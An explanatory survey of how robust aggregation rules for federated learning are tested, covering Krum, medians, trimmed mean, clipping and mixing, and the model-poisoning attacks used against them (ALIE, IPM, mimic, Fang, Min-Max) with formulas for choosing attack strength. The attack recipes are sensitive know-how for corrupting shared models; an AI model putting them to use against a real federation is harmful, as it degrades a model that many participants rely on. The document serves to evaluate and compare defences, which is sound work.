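# How robust aggregation rules for federated learning are tested and compared

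## What is a robust aggregation rule, and what does a test of one consist of?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends a vector of changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients to improve the shared model. The server normally averages them, which works as long as every client is honest and no machine malfunctions. But a single corrupt contribution can shift the average by any amount, and the server cannot inspect the clients' data to find out which contribution is bad. Robust aggregation rules replace the average to limit the damage that corrupt contributions can do.

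Researchers have proposed dozens of these rules, and each team has mostly tested its own. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi complained in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that the field's "wildly disparate assumptions" made its results impossible to compare. González, Guerraoui and colleagues wrote in *ByzFL* (2025) that most results still came from custom code, each with its own attackers and measure of success.

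### One round of training

*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) describes the general procedure for federated training, which runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends some or all of the clients the current model, a vector w of d numbers called parameters. Each client k then takes one or more steps of stochastic gradient descent. In each step, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, on a small batch of its own data, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The client then sends back its update, Δ = w_k − w, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the updates into a single vector, and uses that vector to adjust the shared model.

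In FedSGD, each client takes one step, so its update carries the same information as one gradient. In FedAvg, each client takes several steps before it reports, which saves communication but lets it drift further towards its own data. FedOpt is the general form, in which the server also has its own learning rate or optimiser. Authors use these names loosely. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked algorithm descriptions and code and found that some experiments described as FedAvg had used FedOpt with the server's learning rate set to 1.

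Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) if they all come from the same distribution, and non-IID if they do not, as when one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly the elderly. With non-IID data, honest clients' updates point in different directions, which makes it hard to tell an unusual honest client from an attacker.

### How one client moves the average

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The term comes from older work on unreliable computer networks. In the literature, n is the number of clients and f is the number of Byzantine ones, so the corruption fraction is f/n. The usual threat model pessimistically assumes that Byzantine clients know the server's rule, see the honest updates and act together.

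Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of updates withstands even one such client. In their proof, an attacker who wants the average of n updates to equal some vector u sends n times u, minus the sum of everyone else's updates. The honest updates cancel, and the average is u.

González and colleagues supply an example with their software in which three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). The server would like to recover their mean, (4, 5, 6). A fourth client reverses the sign of that mean and sends (−4, −5, −6). The plain average of all four vectors is (2, 2.5, 3), exactly half the honest mean, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction. If the attacker had sent (−12, −15, −18), the average would have been zero and the model would not have changed. If the attacker multiplies its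 original vector by 100 and sends (−400, −500, −600), the average becomes (−97, −121.25, −145.5), which moves the model in the wrong direction about 24 times as far as the honest mean would have moved it in the right one.

### The main rules

The simplest robust rules treat each of the d coordinates as a separate column of n numbers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two of them in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each column. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the values from the top and bottom of each column and averages the rest. In most tests, the server discards f values from each end. Both rules need an honest majority, n > 2f.

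Krum works with whole vectors instead. A natural first idea is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients defeat it: one sends a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other sits at the shifted centre and wins. Krum therefore ignores remote vectors. Each update x_i gets the score

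$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2,$$

where N_i holds the n − f − 2 updates closest to x_i, and the output is the one update with the lowest score. The proof requires n ≥ 2f + 3. Multi-Krum averages the m lowest-scoring updates, which wastes less of the honest clients' work.

Even a rule as well known as Krum has several versions. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) defines the Krum score with unsquared distances, while the original uses squared ones. Blanchard and colleagues first described Multi-Krum as a loop that runs Krum, removes the winner and runs it again. Their paper mentions a faster method, which scores every client's update once and keeps the best m, only as an alternative whose resilience they had not proved. Later papers usually define Multi-Krum as this faster method.

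Bulyan adds a second stage to a rule like Krum. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) designed it, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, because in a model with many parameters an update can be close to the honest ones in overall distance and still be badly wrong in a single coordinate. Bulyan first applies the base rule repeatedly to select a subset of updates, then averages, in each coordinate, only the selected values nearest to their median. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3. Descriptions again differ, this time on how many values each stage keeps. *FedGraM* (2025) has the first stage keep n − 2f updates and the second average n − 4f values, while *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives n − 2f − 2 and n − 4f − 2.

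The client-count conditions matter in practice because many experiments are small. With 17 clients, they allow up to eight Byzantine clients for the median, seven for Krum and only three for Bulyan. No proven result about Bulyan therefore covers a test with 17 clients and f = 4.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates:

$$\min_z \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\|z-x_k\|,$$

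where α_k is the weight of client k, often its share of the data. Because the distances are not squared, a remote vector pulls no harder than a near one. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built the method known as RFA on it. No closed formula exists, so they approximate the minimum with a smoothed version of the Weiszfeld algorithm, which recomputes a weighted average a few times, at about three times the communication cost of plain averaging. The rule needs no estimate of f and tolerates corrupt clients that hold less than half the total weight. They designed RFA for servers that can see only encrypted sums of updates, and in that setting they explicitly excluded fully Byzantine clients, since every client has to take part faithfully in the repeated averaging. Benchmarks that hand the server all the updates in the clear and apply a geometric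 median test the same formula under a different threat model.

Centered clipping, the rule that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced, starts from a reference vector v, typically the aggregate of the previous round, and moves it towards the updates while capping the pull of each:

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

One client can shift v by at most τ/n per pass, however large its update. The server's operator has to choose the clipping radius τ and the number of passes.

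Divide-and-conquer filtering (DnC) looks for attackers whose updates push together in one direction. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server takes a random subset of the coordinates to reduce computation, subtracts the mean, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the updates differ most. It then projects every update onto that direction, drops those that lie furthest out, and averages the rest. The number dropped is a multiple of f, so this rule too needs an estimate of how many clients are corrupt.

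Unlike all of these rules, FLTrust does not depend on an honest majority. According to *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and computes its own update on it each round. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, or zero if that is negative. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. Whether a server can have such data depends on the application. Krum does not use clean data, so comparing it with FLTrust partly measures the effect of having that data.

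### The example again

The table shows the results of applying several of these rules to the four vectors above. Centered clipping uses a radius of 10 and a single pass, starting from a reference vector of zero.

| Rule | Attacker sends (−4, −5, −6) | Attacker sends (−400, −500, −600) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (2, 2.5, 3) | (−97, −121.25, −145.5) |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) |
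| Coordinate-wise median | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) |
| Geometric median | (4, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 6) |
| Centered clipping | (1.51, 1.94, 2.37) | (1.37, 1.76, 2.16) |

Multiplying the attack by 100 makes the plain mean useless, shifts centered clipping slightly and leaves the other results unchanged. But the trimmed mean is still 1.5 too low in every coordinate. In the first coordinate, the four values are −4, 1, 4 and 7. Trimming removes the attacker's −4 but also the honest 7, so the result is 2.5, while the mean of the three honest values is 4. An attacker can exploit this kind of small bias round after round without sending large vectors.

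The geometric median equals the honest mean here only because one honest update happens to lie midway between the other two. The single pass of centered clipping does worse than the plain mean against the small attack because it starts from zero and clips the longest honest update. Krum needs five clients when f = 1, and this example has only four, but the formula still gives an answer. The three honest updates tie with a score of 27 each, the attacker scores 155, and the original tie-breaking convention (lowest client number) selects (1, 2, 3). Software will generally also compute other rules outside the range where their guarantees are proven.

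### Pre-aggregation

On non-IID data, a robust rule may discard honest clients' updates because they look unusual. Pre-aggregation clips, mixes or groups the updates before the rule combines them, so that the honest ones lie closer together.

Bucketing randomly divides the updates into buckets of s and passes each bucket's average to the aggregation rule. These averages vary less than single updates, but each Byzantine client can corrupt a whole bucket. The rule may therefore receive up to f bad inputs out of n/s instead of n, so Krum's condition tightens from 2f + 2 < n to 2f + 2 < n/s. With 17 clients in buckets of two, the largest f that Krum's condition allows falls from seven to three.

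Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) involves no randomness. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replace every update by the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, itself included:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}x_{i:j},$$

where x_{i:j} is the j-th closest update to x_i. In the four-vector example the three nearest neighbours of every honest update are the three honest updates, so all of them turn into (4, 5, 6). The small attacker's vector becomes (0.33, 0.67, 1). A trimmed mean of these four gives (4, 5, 6), and the bias of 1.5 is gone. It stays away when the attacker multiplies its vector by 100. Honest clients in real training are rarely so neatly separated from the attacker, but the mechanism is the same.

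Clipping, which takes the least computation of the three, shortens any update whose length exceeds a threshold. The threshold may be constant or, as in adaptive robust clipping (ARC), change with the updates. Any of these steps can be combined with any rule, so results reported for "the median" may be for the median alone or for the median applied after one or two such steps.

### Why the theory does not settle the ranking

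Most of these rules come with a proof, and one might hope to rank them by their guarantees. The most common yardstick is due to Allouah and colleagues. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f updates that might be the honest ones,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where x̄_S is the mean of S. In words, the squared error of the rule is never more than κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the attackers send. In the small example the honest variance is 18 and the trimmed mean's squared error is 6.75, a ratio of 0.375. For the plain mean the ratio is 1.07 under the small attack and about 2,700 under the large one. It has no ceiling, so the plain mean has no finite κ. No rule at all can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which means that some error is unavoidable as soon as honest clients disagree.

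The same paper lists guarantees and reports an experiment whose results do not match them. The experiment trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, on strongly non-IID data. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy over five attacks. Without an attacker, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy.

| Rule | κ for n = 17, f = 4, numerical constants ignored | Worst-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy with NNM |
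|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.64 | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Krum | 1.44 | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.09 | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 2.09 | 57.9% | 75.3% |

A smaller κ means a stronger guarantee, so the trimmed mean, which has the smallest κ, should be the most accurate. Yet the geometric median was twice as accurate, though its guarantee is tied for the weakest. It also beat the coordinate-wise median, which has the same guarantee, by 38 points. The accuracies of these three rules varied by roughly ten points across the five repetitions, too little to explain a gap of that size. This one small experiment, run by the inventors of NNM, shows that κ is a poor predictor of accuracy, but it cannot show that the geometric median is the better rule in general.

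The values in the table leave out constants that are large enough to reverse the order. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derived upper and lower bounds on the best possible κ for Krum and gave the first proof that the common version of Multi-Krum has a finite κ. For 17 clients and f = 4, their formulas put κ between 1.6 and 8.4 for Krum and between 1.8 and 5.3 for Multi-Krum (with m = n − f). The second range lies within the first, so the bounds do not yet show which rule is more robust in this setting, although several published experiments favour Multi-Krum. The guarantees for a given rule also change as proofs improve. Allouah and colleagues removed a dependence on the number of parameters from earlier bounds for the median and the trimmed mean, and Bareilles and colleagues later showed that the bounds for Krum, which Allouah and colleagues had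 called tight, were loose.

A guarantee also differs from a test against the attacks that people actually run, because it has to cover the worst possible arrangement of honest and Byzantine vectors, which may never occur in training. For example, under the theorem for NNM, adding it to a rule with coefficient κ gives a new coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). This bound can be smaller than κ only when f is below about a tenth of n. For n = 17 and f = 4 it is about 2.5(κ + 1), which is larger than κ for every rule. Yet in an experiment with those values, adding NNM raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 27% to 79%. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case approach misses this improvement and suspect that an average-case analysis would capture it.

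Proofs also rest on assumptions about the honest updates, and those assumptions differ from paper to paper. Blanchard and colleagues require honest gradients to be IID and their noise to be small compared with the gradient itself. With n = 17 and f = 4, their condition works out to a gradient nearly ten times as long as the typical deviation of one client's estimate. Near the end of training the gradient shrinks towards zero and the condition must fail, so the theorem brings the model only into a region where the error surface is nearly flat. Yin and colleagues assume that every client holds the same number of examples, q, all from one distribution. For strongly convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), their error for the trimmed mean is then of order

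$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}},$$

which no algorithm can beat by more than constants and logarithmic factors. The median carries an extra term of order 1/q. Neural networks are not strongly convex, and the setting excludes non-IID clients.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee doesn't bound test accuracy, which is what users care about. The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues bounds the squared length of the gradient at the final model by 4κG² plus a term that vanishes with longer training. Here G² measures how far apart the honest clients' gradients are. Two models with equally small gradients can classify very different shares of the test images correctly, so ranking the rules requires experiments.

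### What an experiment has to fix

An experiment simulates a federation, usually on one machine. The experimenter splits a public dataset among simulated clients, makes some of them Byzantine, trains with the rule under test and evaluates the final model. The table compares the choices made at each step in the sample configuration file that comes with González and colleagues' library and in the MNIST experiments of Allouah and colleagues.

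| Choice | Sample file, González and colleagues | MNIST experiments, Allouah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and model | MNIST, small convolutional network | MNIST, small convolutional network |
| Division among clients | Similarity parameter 1.0, 0.66 or 0.33 | Dirichlet split, α = 0.1, 1 or 10 |
| Training algorithm | FedAvg, five local steps, 60% of clients per round | One momentum vector per client per step, all clients |
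| Learning rate, momentum, batch size | 0.1, 0.9, 25 | 0.75, 0.9, 25 |
| Length and repetitions | 800 steps, three random seeds | 800 steps, five random seeds |
| Clients | 10 honest plus f = 1 to 4 | 17 in total, f = 4, 6 or 8 |
| Rules | Median and trimmed mean, after clipping | Krum, median, trimmed mean and geometric median, each alone, with bucketing and with NNM |
| Attacks | Two | Five |
| Score | Test accuracy every 50 steps | Highest test accuracy during training, then the lowest over attacks |

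These two have an unusual amount in common, since they come from overlapping groups and use the same dataset and batch size, but their results are not comparable. The learning rates differ by a factor of seven. One adds Byzantine clients to a fixed group of honest clients, so the Byzantine fraction ranges from 9% to 29%. The other keeps the total at 17 clients and replaces honest ones with Byzantine ones, which raises the fraction from 24% to 47% but also removes honest data.

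A public dataset has no natural owners, so the experimenter has to divide it among the clients. In a Dirichlet split, the experimenter draws each client's mix of classes at random, and a parameter α sets how unequal the mixes are. At α = 10, most clients hold similar amounts of every digit, while at α = 0.1 many hold only one or two digits. The similarity parameter in the sample file ranges from 0 for the most unequal distributions to 1.0 for identical ones.

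How many clients take part in each round affects whether the proofs apply. Federations of a few institutions (cross-silo) can have every client report in every round. Federations of thousands of phones or more (cross-device) sample a few per round, and a sample may contain a Byzantine majority even if the federation as a whole does not. To avoid this, Li and colleagues had all clients take part in every round of their benchmark.

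Some choices in a test are easy to overlook because they look like part of the rule. One is the value of f, which Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and NNM all take as an input. Experimenters commonly set it to the true number of attackers, which no real server would know. The median and the geometric median do not need f. Two other such choices are whether the attackers know the rule and whether to report clean accuracy, the accuracy that the rule reaches when no client attacks. A rule that discards most updates loses accuracy even without an attack.

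Each combination of settings needs its own complete training run, so even the small sample file, with four values of f, three data divisions, two rules, two attacks and three seeds, requires 144 runs.

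## Which attacks are used in tests, and how strong are they?

To test a rule, an experimenter has to choose what the Byzantine clients send. Most papers choose from a short list of untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Each attack specifies how to compute the malicious vector, usually with a parameter that sets the attack's strength. Papers that use the same attack often set this parameter differently.

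The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, classify attackers by whether they see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the server's rule. They note that an attacker with both kinds of knowledge is the usual assumption but has limited practical significance. A simulation keeps all the updates in one computer's memory, so giving them to the attacker takes no extra work. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, defend the assumption as a way to estimate the upper limit of the threat.

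In the table, x̄ is the mean of the honest updates in the current round, and σ is the vector of their standard deviations, one per coordinate.

| Attack | What a Byzantine client sends | What sets the strength | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | A random vector | Variance of the noise | Nothing |
| Sign flipping | −λ times its own honest update | λ, often 1 | Its own data |
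| Label flipping | An update trained on wrong labels | Share of labels changed | Its own data |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | −εx̄ | ε | The honest mean |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | x̄ − zσ | z | Honest mean and spread, or an estimate |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest update | Choice of client to copy | The honest updates |
| Fang (Stat-Opt) | A vector that pushes against the direction of training | A search or the honest extremes, depending on the rule | The rule, plus honest updates or an estimate |
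| Min-Max, Min-Sum (Dyn-Opt) | x̄ + γp, for a chosen direction p | A search for the largest allowed γ | Honest updates, or an estimate |

### Noise, flipped signs and flipped labels

The Gaussian attack replaces the update with random noise. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the noise has mean zero and the experimenter picks the variance. High variance ruins the plain mean, but it also puts the malicious vectors far from all the others, where most robust rules discard them. Fang and colleagues instead fitted a normal distribution to each parameter across all clients and drew the malicious values from it, so the malicious updates looked much like the others. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, a network trained on MNIST misclassified 10% of test images under Krum, compared with 11% without an attack, and 6% under the median with or without the attack. The largest effect they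 saw in a neural network was on images of tumour tissue, where the trimmed mean's error rose from 17% to 25%.

Sign flipping targets the plain mean. With λ = 1 and IID data, each attacker roughly cancels one honest client, so the mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f/n without changing direction. Rules that compare distances catch the attack early in training, when the honest updates point in clearly similar directions. Later, the gradient is small relative to the noise in each update, and a flipped update no longer stands out. Implementations also differ in which vector the attacker reverses. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), an audit of aggregation rules on hospital data, each attacker reverses its own update. In the library of González and colleagues, as in the four-vector example, the attacker reverses the honest mean, which makes the attack identical to IPM with ε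 = 1.

In label flipping, the attacker corrupts its training data but otherwise follows the protocol. It usually changes label l to L − 1 − l, where L is the number of classes, so with ten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. The attacker needs no access to other clients, and a hospital with a faulty labelling system could produce the same effect by accident. Zhang and colleagues list two more variants, one that assigns random labels and one that assigns a fixed target label. Their benchmark uses the targeted variant, so their label-flipping results measure something different from results for the untargeted attack.

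Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) suggest in *Fall of Empires* why label flipping does little to the median. The gradients it produces probably fall on both sides of the honest values in each coordinate, so they don't pull the median in one direction. This explanation can't be complete, because in Fang and colleagues' MNIST experiment label flipping raised the median's error from 6% to 16% while barely affecting Krum and the trimmed mean.

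### Inner product manipulation

IPM is based on an objection to the proofs behind robust rules, which bound only the output's distance from the honest mean. For the model to improve, the output must also have a positive inner product with the true gradient, so that the two point in roughly the same direction. The gradient shrinks as training converges, and an error of constant size eventually becomes large enough by comparison to reverse the output's direction. Xie and colleagues therefore have all attackers send −εx̄, which points opposite to the honest mean x̄.

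The best ε depends on the rule, and against the median it should be large. In a one-dimensional example from Xie and colleagues, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The attackers only have to send values below all the honest ones. The median is then the lowest honest value, which is negative here because the honest clients disagree. When there is one fewer attacker than honest clients (n = 2f + 1), Xie and colleagues prove that such an attack can reverse the median, on average, if the true gradient in every coordinate is smaller than the standard deviation divided by √(n − f − 1). For 12 attackers among 25 clients, this threshold is 0.29 standard deviations.

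A small ε works better against Krum. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, and attackers who all send the same vector are at distance zero from one another. If ε is small, that vector is also close to the honest updates. In a second example, six honest clients send values from 0 to 0.5 and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker gets a Krum score of 0.0244, while the best honest client gets 0.0304, so Krum selects an attacker. In experiments with 11 attackers among 25 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Krum failed for small ε and even at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. The original tests of Krum used an opposite vector scaled to a large length, which Krum can reject.

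Under IPM, the plain mean equals the honest mean multiplied by (n − f − εf)/n. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and ε = 0.1, this factor is 0.78, so training only slows down. The attackers would need ε above 4 to reverse it. Published tests often use small values of ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses 0.1, and Malkani uses 0.5. A test with only these values can make plain averaging look safer than a robust rule, even though plain averaging fails when ε is large enough.

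### A Little Is Enough

In the ALIE attack, from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), every attacker sends the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations in each coordinate. (The paper's algorithm adds the shift, while many later versions subtract it.) The malicious values stay within the ordinary variation between honest clients in each coordinate, but they all err in the same direction.

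This defeats the median because some honest clients' values lie further out than the attackers' on the same side. Together with the attackers, these clients form a majority, so the malicious value becomes the median. Krum's failure depends on the number of parameters, d. Suppose the honest updates scatter independently around their mean, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The squared distance is then about 2dσ² between two honest updates, but only about (1 + z²)dσ² between a malicious update and an honest one. If z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another. Bulyan has both problems because its first stage uses Krum and may select most of the attackers, who can then make up nearly half of the updates that reach its second stage.

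Plain averaging is less affected than the robust rules because it dilutes the attackers' shift from z standard deviations to zf/n, where f of the n clients are malicious. When Baruch and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a fifth of the clients and z = 1, the model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum.

Authors disagree on how much an ALIE attacker must know. Baruch and colleagues presented the attack as needing only the corrupted clients' data, which is enough to estimate the mean and spread of all clients' updates when the data is IID. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say it assumes complete knowledge of the honest gradients. Simulations often give the attacker that knowledge. On non-IID data, an estimate from a few corrupted clients could be far off.

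### How strong is ALIE by default?

Baruch and colleagues also supplied a formula for z. The attackers want the largest shift at which their value still becomes the median. A majority requires ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ clients, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so the f attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients to lie further out than they do. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the right z is the one that leaves a share s/(n − f) of them beyond it:

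$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-f-s}{n-f}\right)=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution.

With 50 clients, a majority is 26. If 24 clients are Byzantine, they need only two of the 26 honest clients on their side, so the fraction is 24/26, or 0.92, and z is about 1.43. If 10 are Byzantine, they need 16 of the 40 honest clients. The attackers must stay close to the centre for that many honest values to lie beyond them, so the fraction falls to 24/40 and z to about 0.25. The number of attackers drops by a little more than half, but each is also nearly six times weaker, so their combined shift of the plain mean falls from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.05.

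There are two versions of this formula. The February 2019 preprint uses (n − s)/n, which counts the attackers among the clients who follow the normal distribution, and gives z = 1.75 for the first example. The other version counts only honest clients in the fraction. It appears in a reviewer's report published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, and in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), which obtains z ≈ 0.25 for 5 attackers among 25 clients. The table applies both versions to several federation sizes.

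| n | f | Fraction, honest clients only | z | z by the February 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 24/26 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 24/40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 51 | 12 | 25/39 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 17 | 8 | 8/9 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| 17 | 4 | 8/13 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1 | 2/5 | below 0 | 0 |

The third row is the setting in which Baruch and colleagues compared rules on MNIST. They set z to 1.5 there instead of 0.60, and justified this by the example with 24 attackers among 50. The MNIST results in the original paper thus come from an attack at least two and a half times as strong as the paper's own formula prescribes for that federation.

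The formula breaks down in the last row. With six clients, a majority is four, so a single attacker would need three of the five honest clients to lie further out than itself. But no more than half of them can be expected to lie beyond a value that is already past the mean. The fraction is 0.4, below one half, so the corresponding quantile is negative. Malkani, whose federations have four or six hospitals, reports z = 0 for one attacker, which means the attacker sends the exact mean and does no harm. He marked these runs as degenerate, left them out of his averages over attacks and added a variant with z fixed at 1.

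Large federations are affected too. With a single attacker, the fraction is never above one half, however many clients there are, and with two attackers it is exactly one half whenever n is even. In all these cases the default attack can only send the mean, so a rule's perfect score against it is meaningless. At corruption fractions of 10% or 20%, which are common in tests, default ALIE can send something other than the mean, but it is weak. Two papers can both report that a rule "withstands ALIE" even though one used a shift of 1.5 standard deviations and the other 0.25.

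The same z can produce attacks of different strength, because the attack is measured in units of σ. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* gives high variance between the workers' gradients as a condition for the attack to succeed. Baruch and colleagues tested the effect directly by shifting every client's parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST, and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, where variance between clients is higher.

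### Mimic

In the mimic attack, every Byzantine client copies the update of the same honest client, so no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. Karimireddy and colleagues designed it to exploit the tendency of robust rules to follow the majority and ignore the other clients, which matters when the data are non-IID.

Suppose ten honest clients send +1 and ten send −1, so their mean is 0. If five attackers copy an honest client that sent +1, the plain mean moves only to 0.2, but the median jumps to +1, ignoring the half of the honest clients that sent −1.

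To pick the client to copy, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data and find the direction along which they vary most. They then choose the client whose updates add up to the largest total along that direction. The attack has no strength parameter. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 5 attackers among 25 clients:

| Rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
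|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The mimic attack, which copies an honest client, does almost no harm on IID data because each client is representative of the rest. Including it in a test with IID data therefore adds almost nothing. On non-IID data, the plain mean outperformed every robust rule in the experiment.

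### Attacks that search for their own strength

The remaining attacks do not use a preset strength. In Fang and colleagues' attacks, the attackers first work out whether each model parameter would rise or fall in the current round without an attack, and record this as s_j = +1 or −1. They then try to push the aggregate as far as possible in the opposite direction by maximising sᵀ(w − w′), where w is the new global model without the attack and w′ is the model with it. How they do this depends on the aggregation rule.

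Against Krum, one attacker sends an update of −λs, and the others send nearly identical vectors to give it close neighbours. The attacker starts with λ at an upper bound derived from the honest updates and halves it until Krum would select the malicious vector. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attackers don't need to search. If a parameter would rise, they all send values just below the smallest honest one, and if it would fall, they send values just above the largest. This produces the same kind of bias as in the four-vector example, but always against the direction of training.

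An attacker that can't see the honest updates estimates s from its own clients' data. It uses values three to four standard deviations from its own clients' mean instead of the honest extremes. On MNIST, this hardly weakened the attack against Krum. The network's error rose from 11% without an attack to 75%, compared with 77% when the attacker had full knowledge. The attack against the trimmed mean weakened more, raising the error from 6% to 14%, compared with 23% under full knowledge.

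Researchers disagree more about whether the attacker needs to know the rule. Fang and colleagues found that vectors crafted for one rule also harm others, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the attack has no noticeable impact unless the attacker knows the rule. A benchmark that applies the Krum version to every rule may therefore be an easy test for most of them.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, do not need to know the rule. They assume only that any robust rule will be suspicious of a vector that lies far from the honest ones. The attacker fixes a direction p and moves from the honest mean along it as far as a distance limit allows. For Min-Max, the malicious vector m = x̄ + γp may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

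$$\max_i \|m-x_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \|m-x_i\|^2\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

The direction p can be the reversed honest mean, the reversed signs of that mean, or −σ. With −σ, the attack becomes ALIE with a strength that the attacker recalculates every round. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) also distinguishes ALIE and IPM, which keep one strength throughout training, from attacks that start from the same formulas but optimise the strength at each step.

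In the earlier example, the honest vectors were (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). With p = −σ, the attacker can lower every coordinate of their mean by up to 3 without moving it further from (7, 8, 9) than (1, 2, 3) is. Both versions of the attack therefore send (1, 2, 3), an exact copy of an honest update. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), the same result as when the attacker sent (−400, −500, −600). The geometric median equalled the honest mean under that crude attack, but it does worse here because any point between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) now minimises the sum of distances.

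The distance calculation for ALIE also gives the strength of Min-Max in a model with many parameters. If honest updates scatter independently and equally in all coordinates, Min-Max reaches its distance limit when 1 + γ² = 2, so γ is about 1. Min-Sum gives nearly the same value, and neither value depends on the number of attackers. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, Min-Max in the direction −σ is about four times as strong as default ALIE, although both attacks send vectors of the same form. On non-IID data, the most distant pair of honest clients is further apart, which loosens the limit.

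### Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM

González and colleagues' library contains searched versions of ALIE and IPM that, unlike Min-Max, do use the server's rule. In each round, the attacker tries a range of strengths τ, runs the rule on the resulting set of updates, and keeps the strength that moves the output furthest from the honest mean:

$$\tau_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\;\big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_{n-f},\,a(\tau),\dots,a(\tau))-\bar{x}\big\|,$$

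where a(τ) is the malicious vector, which all f attackers send. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tunes ALIE in the same way against the trimmed mean.

With this search, a single attacker among six clients no longer has to send the mean, as it did under the default formula, and ε can be small against Krum and large against the median. The objective is the same distance that Allouah and colleagues use to define the coefficient κ, so each search finds a concrete case that κ has to cover.

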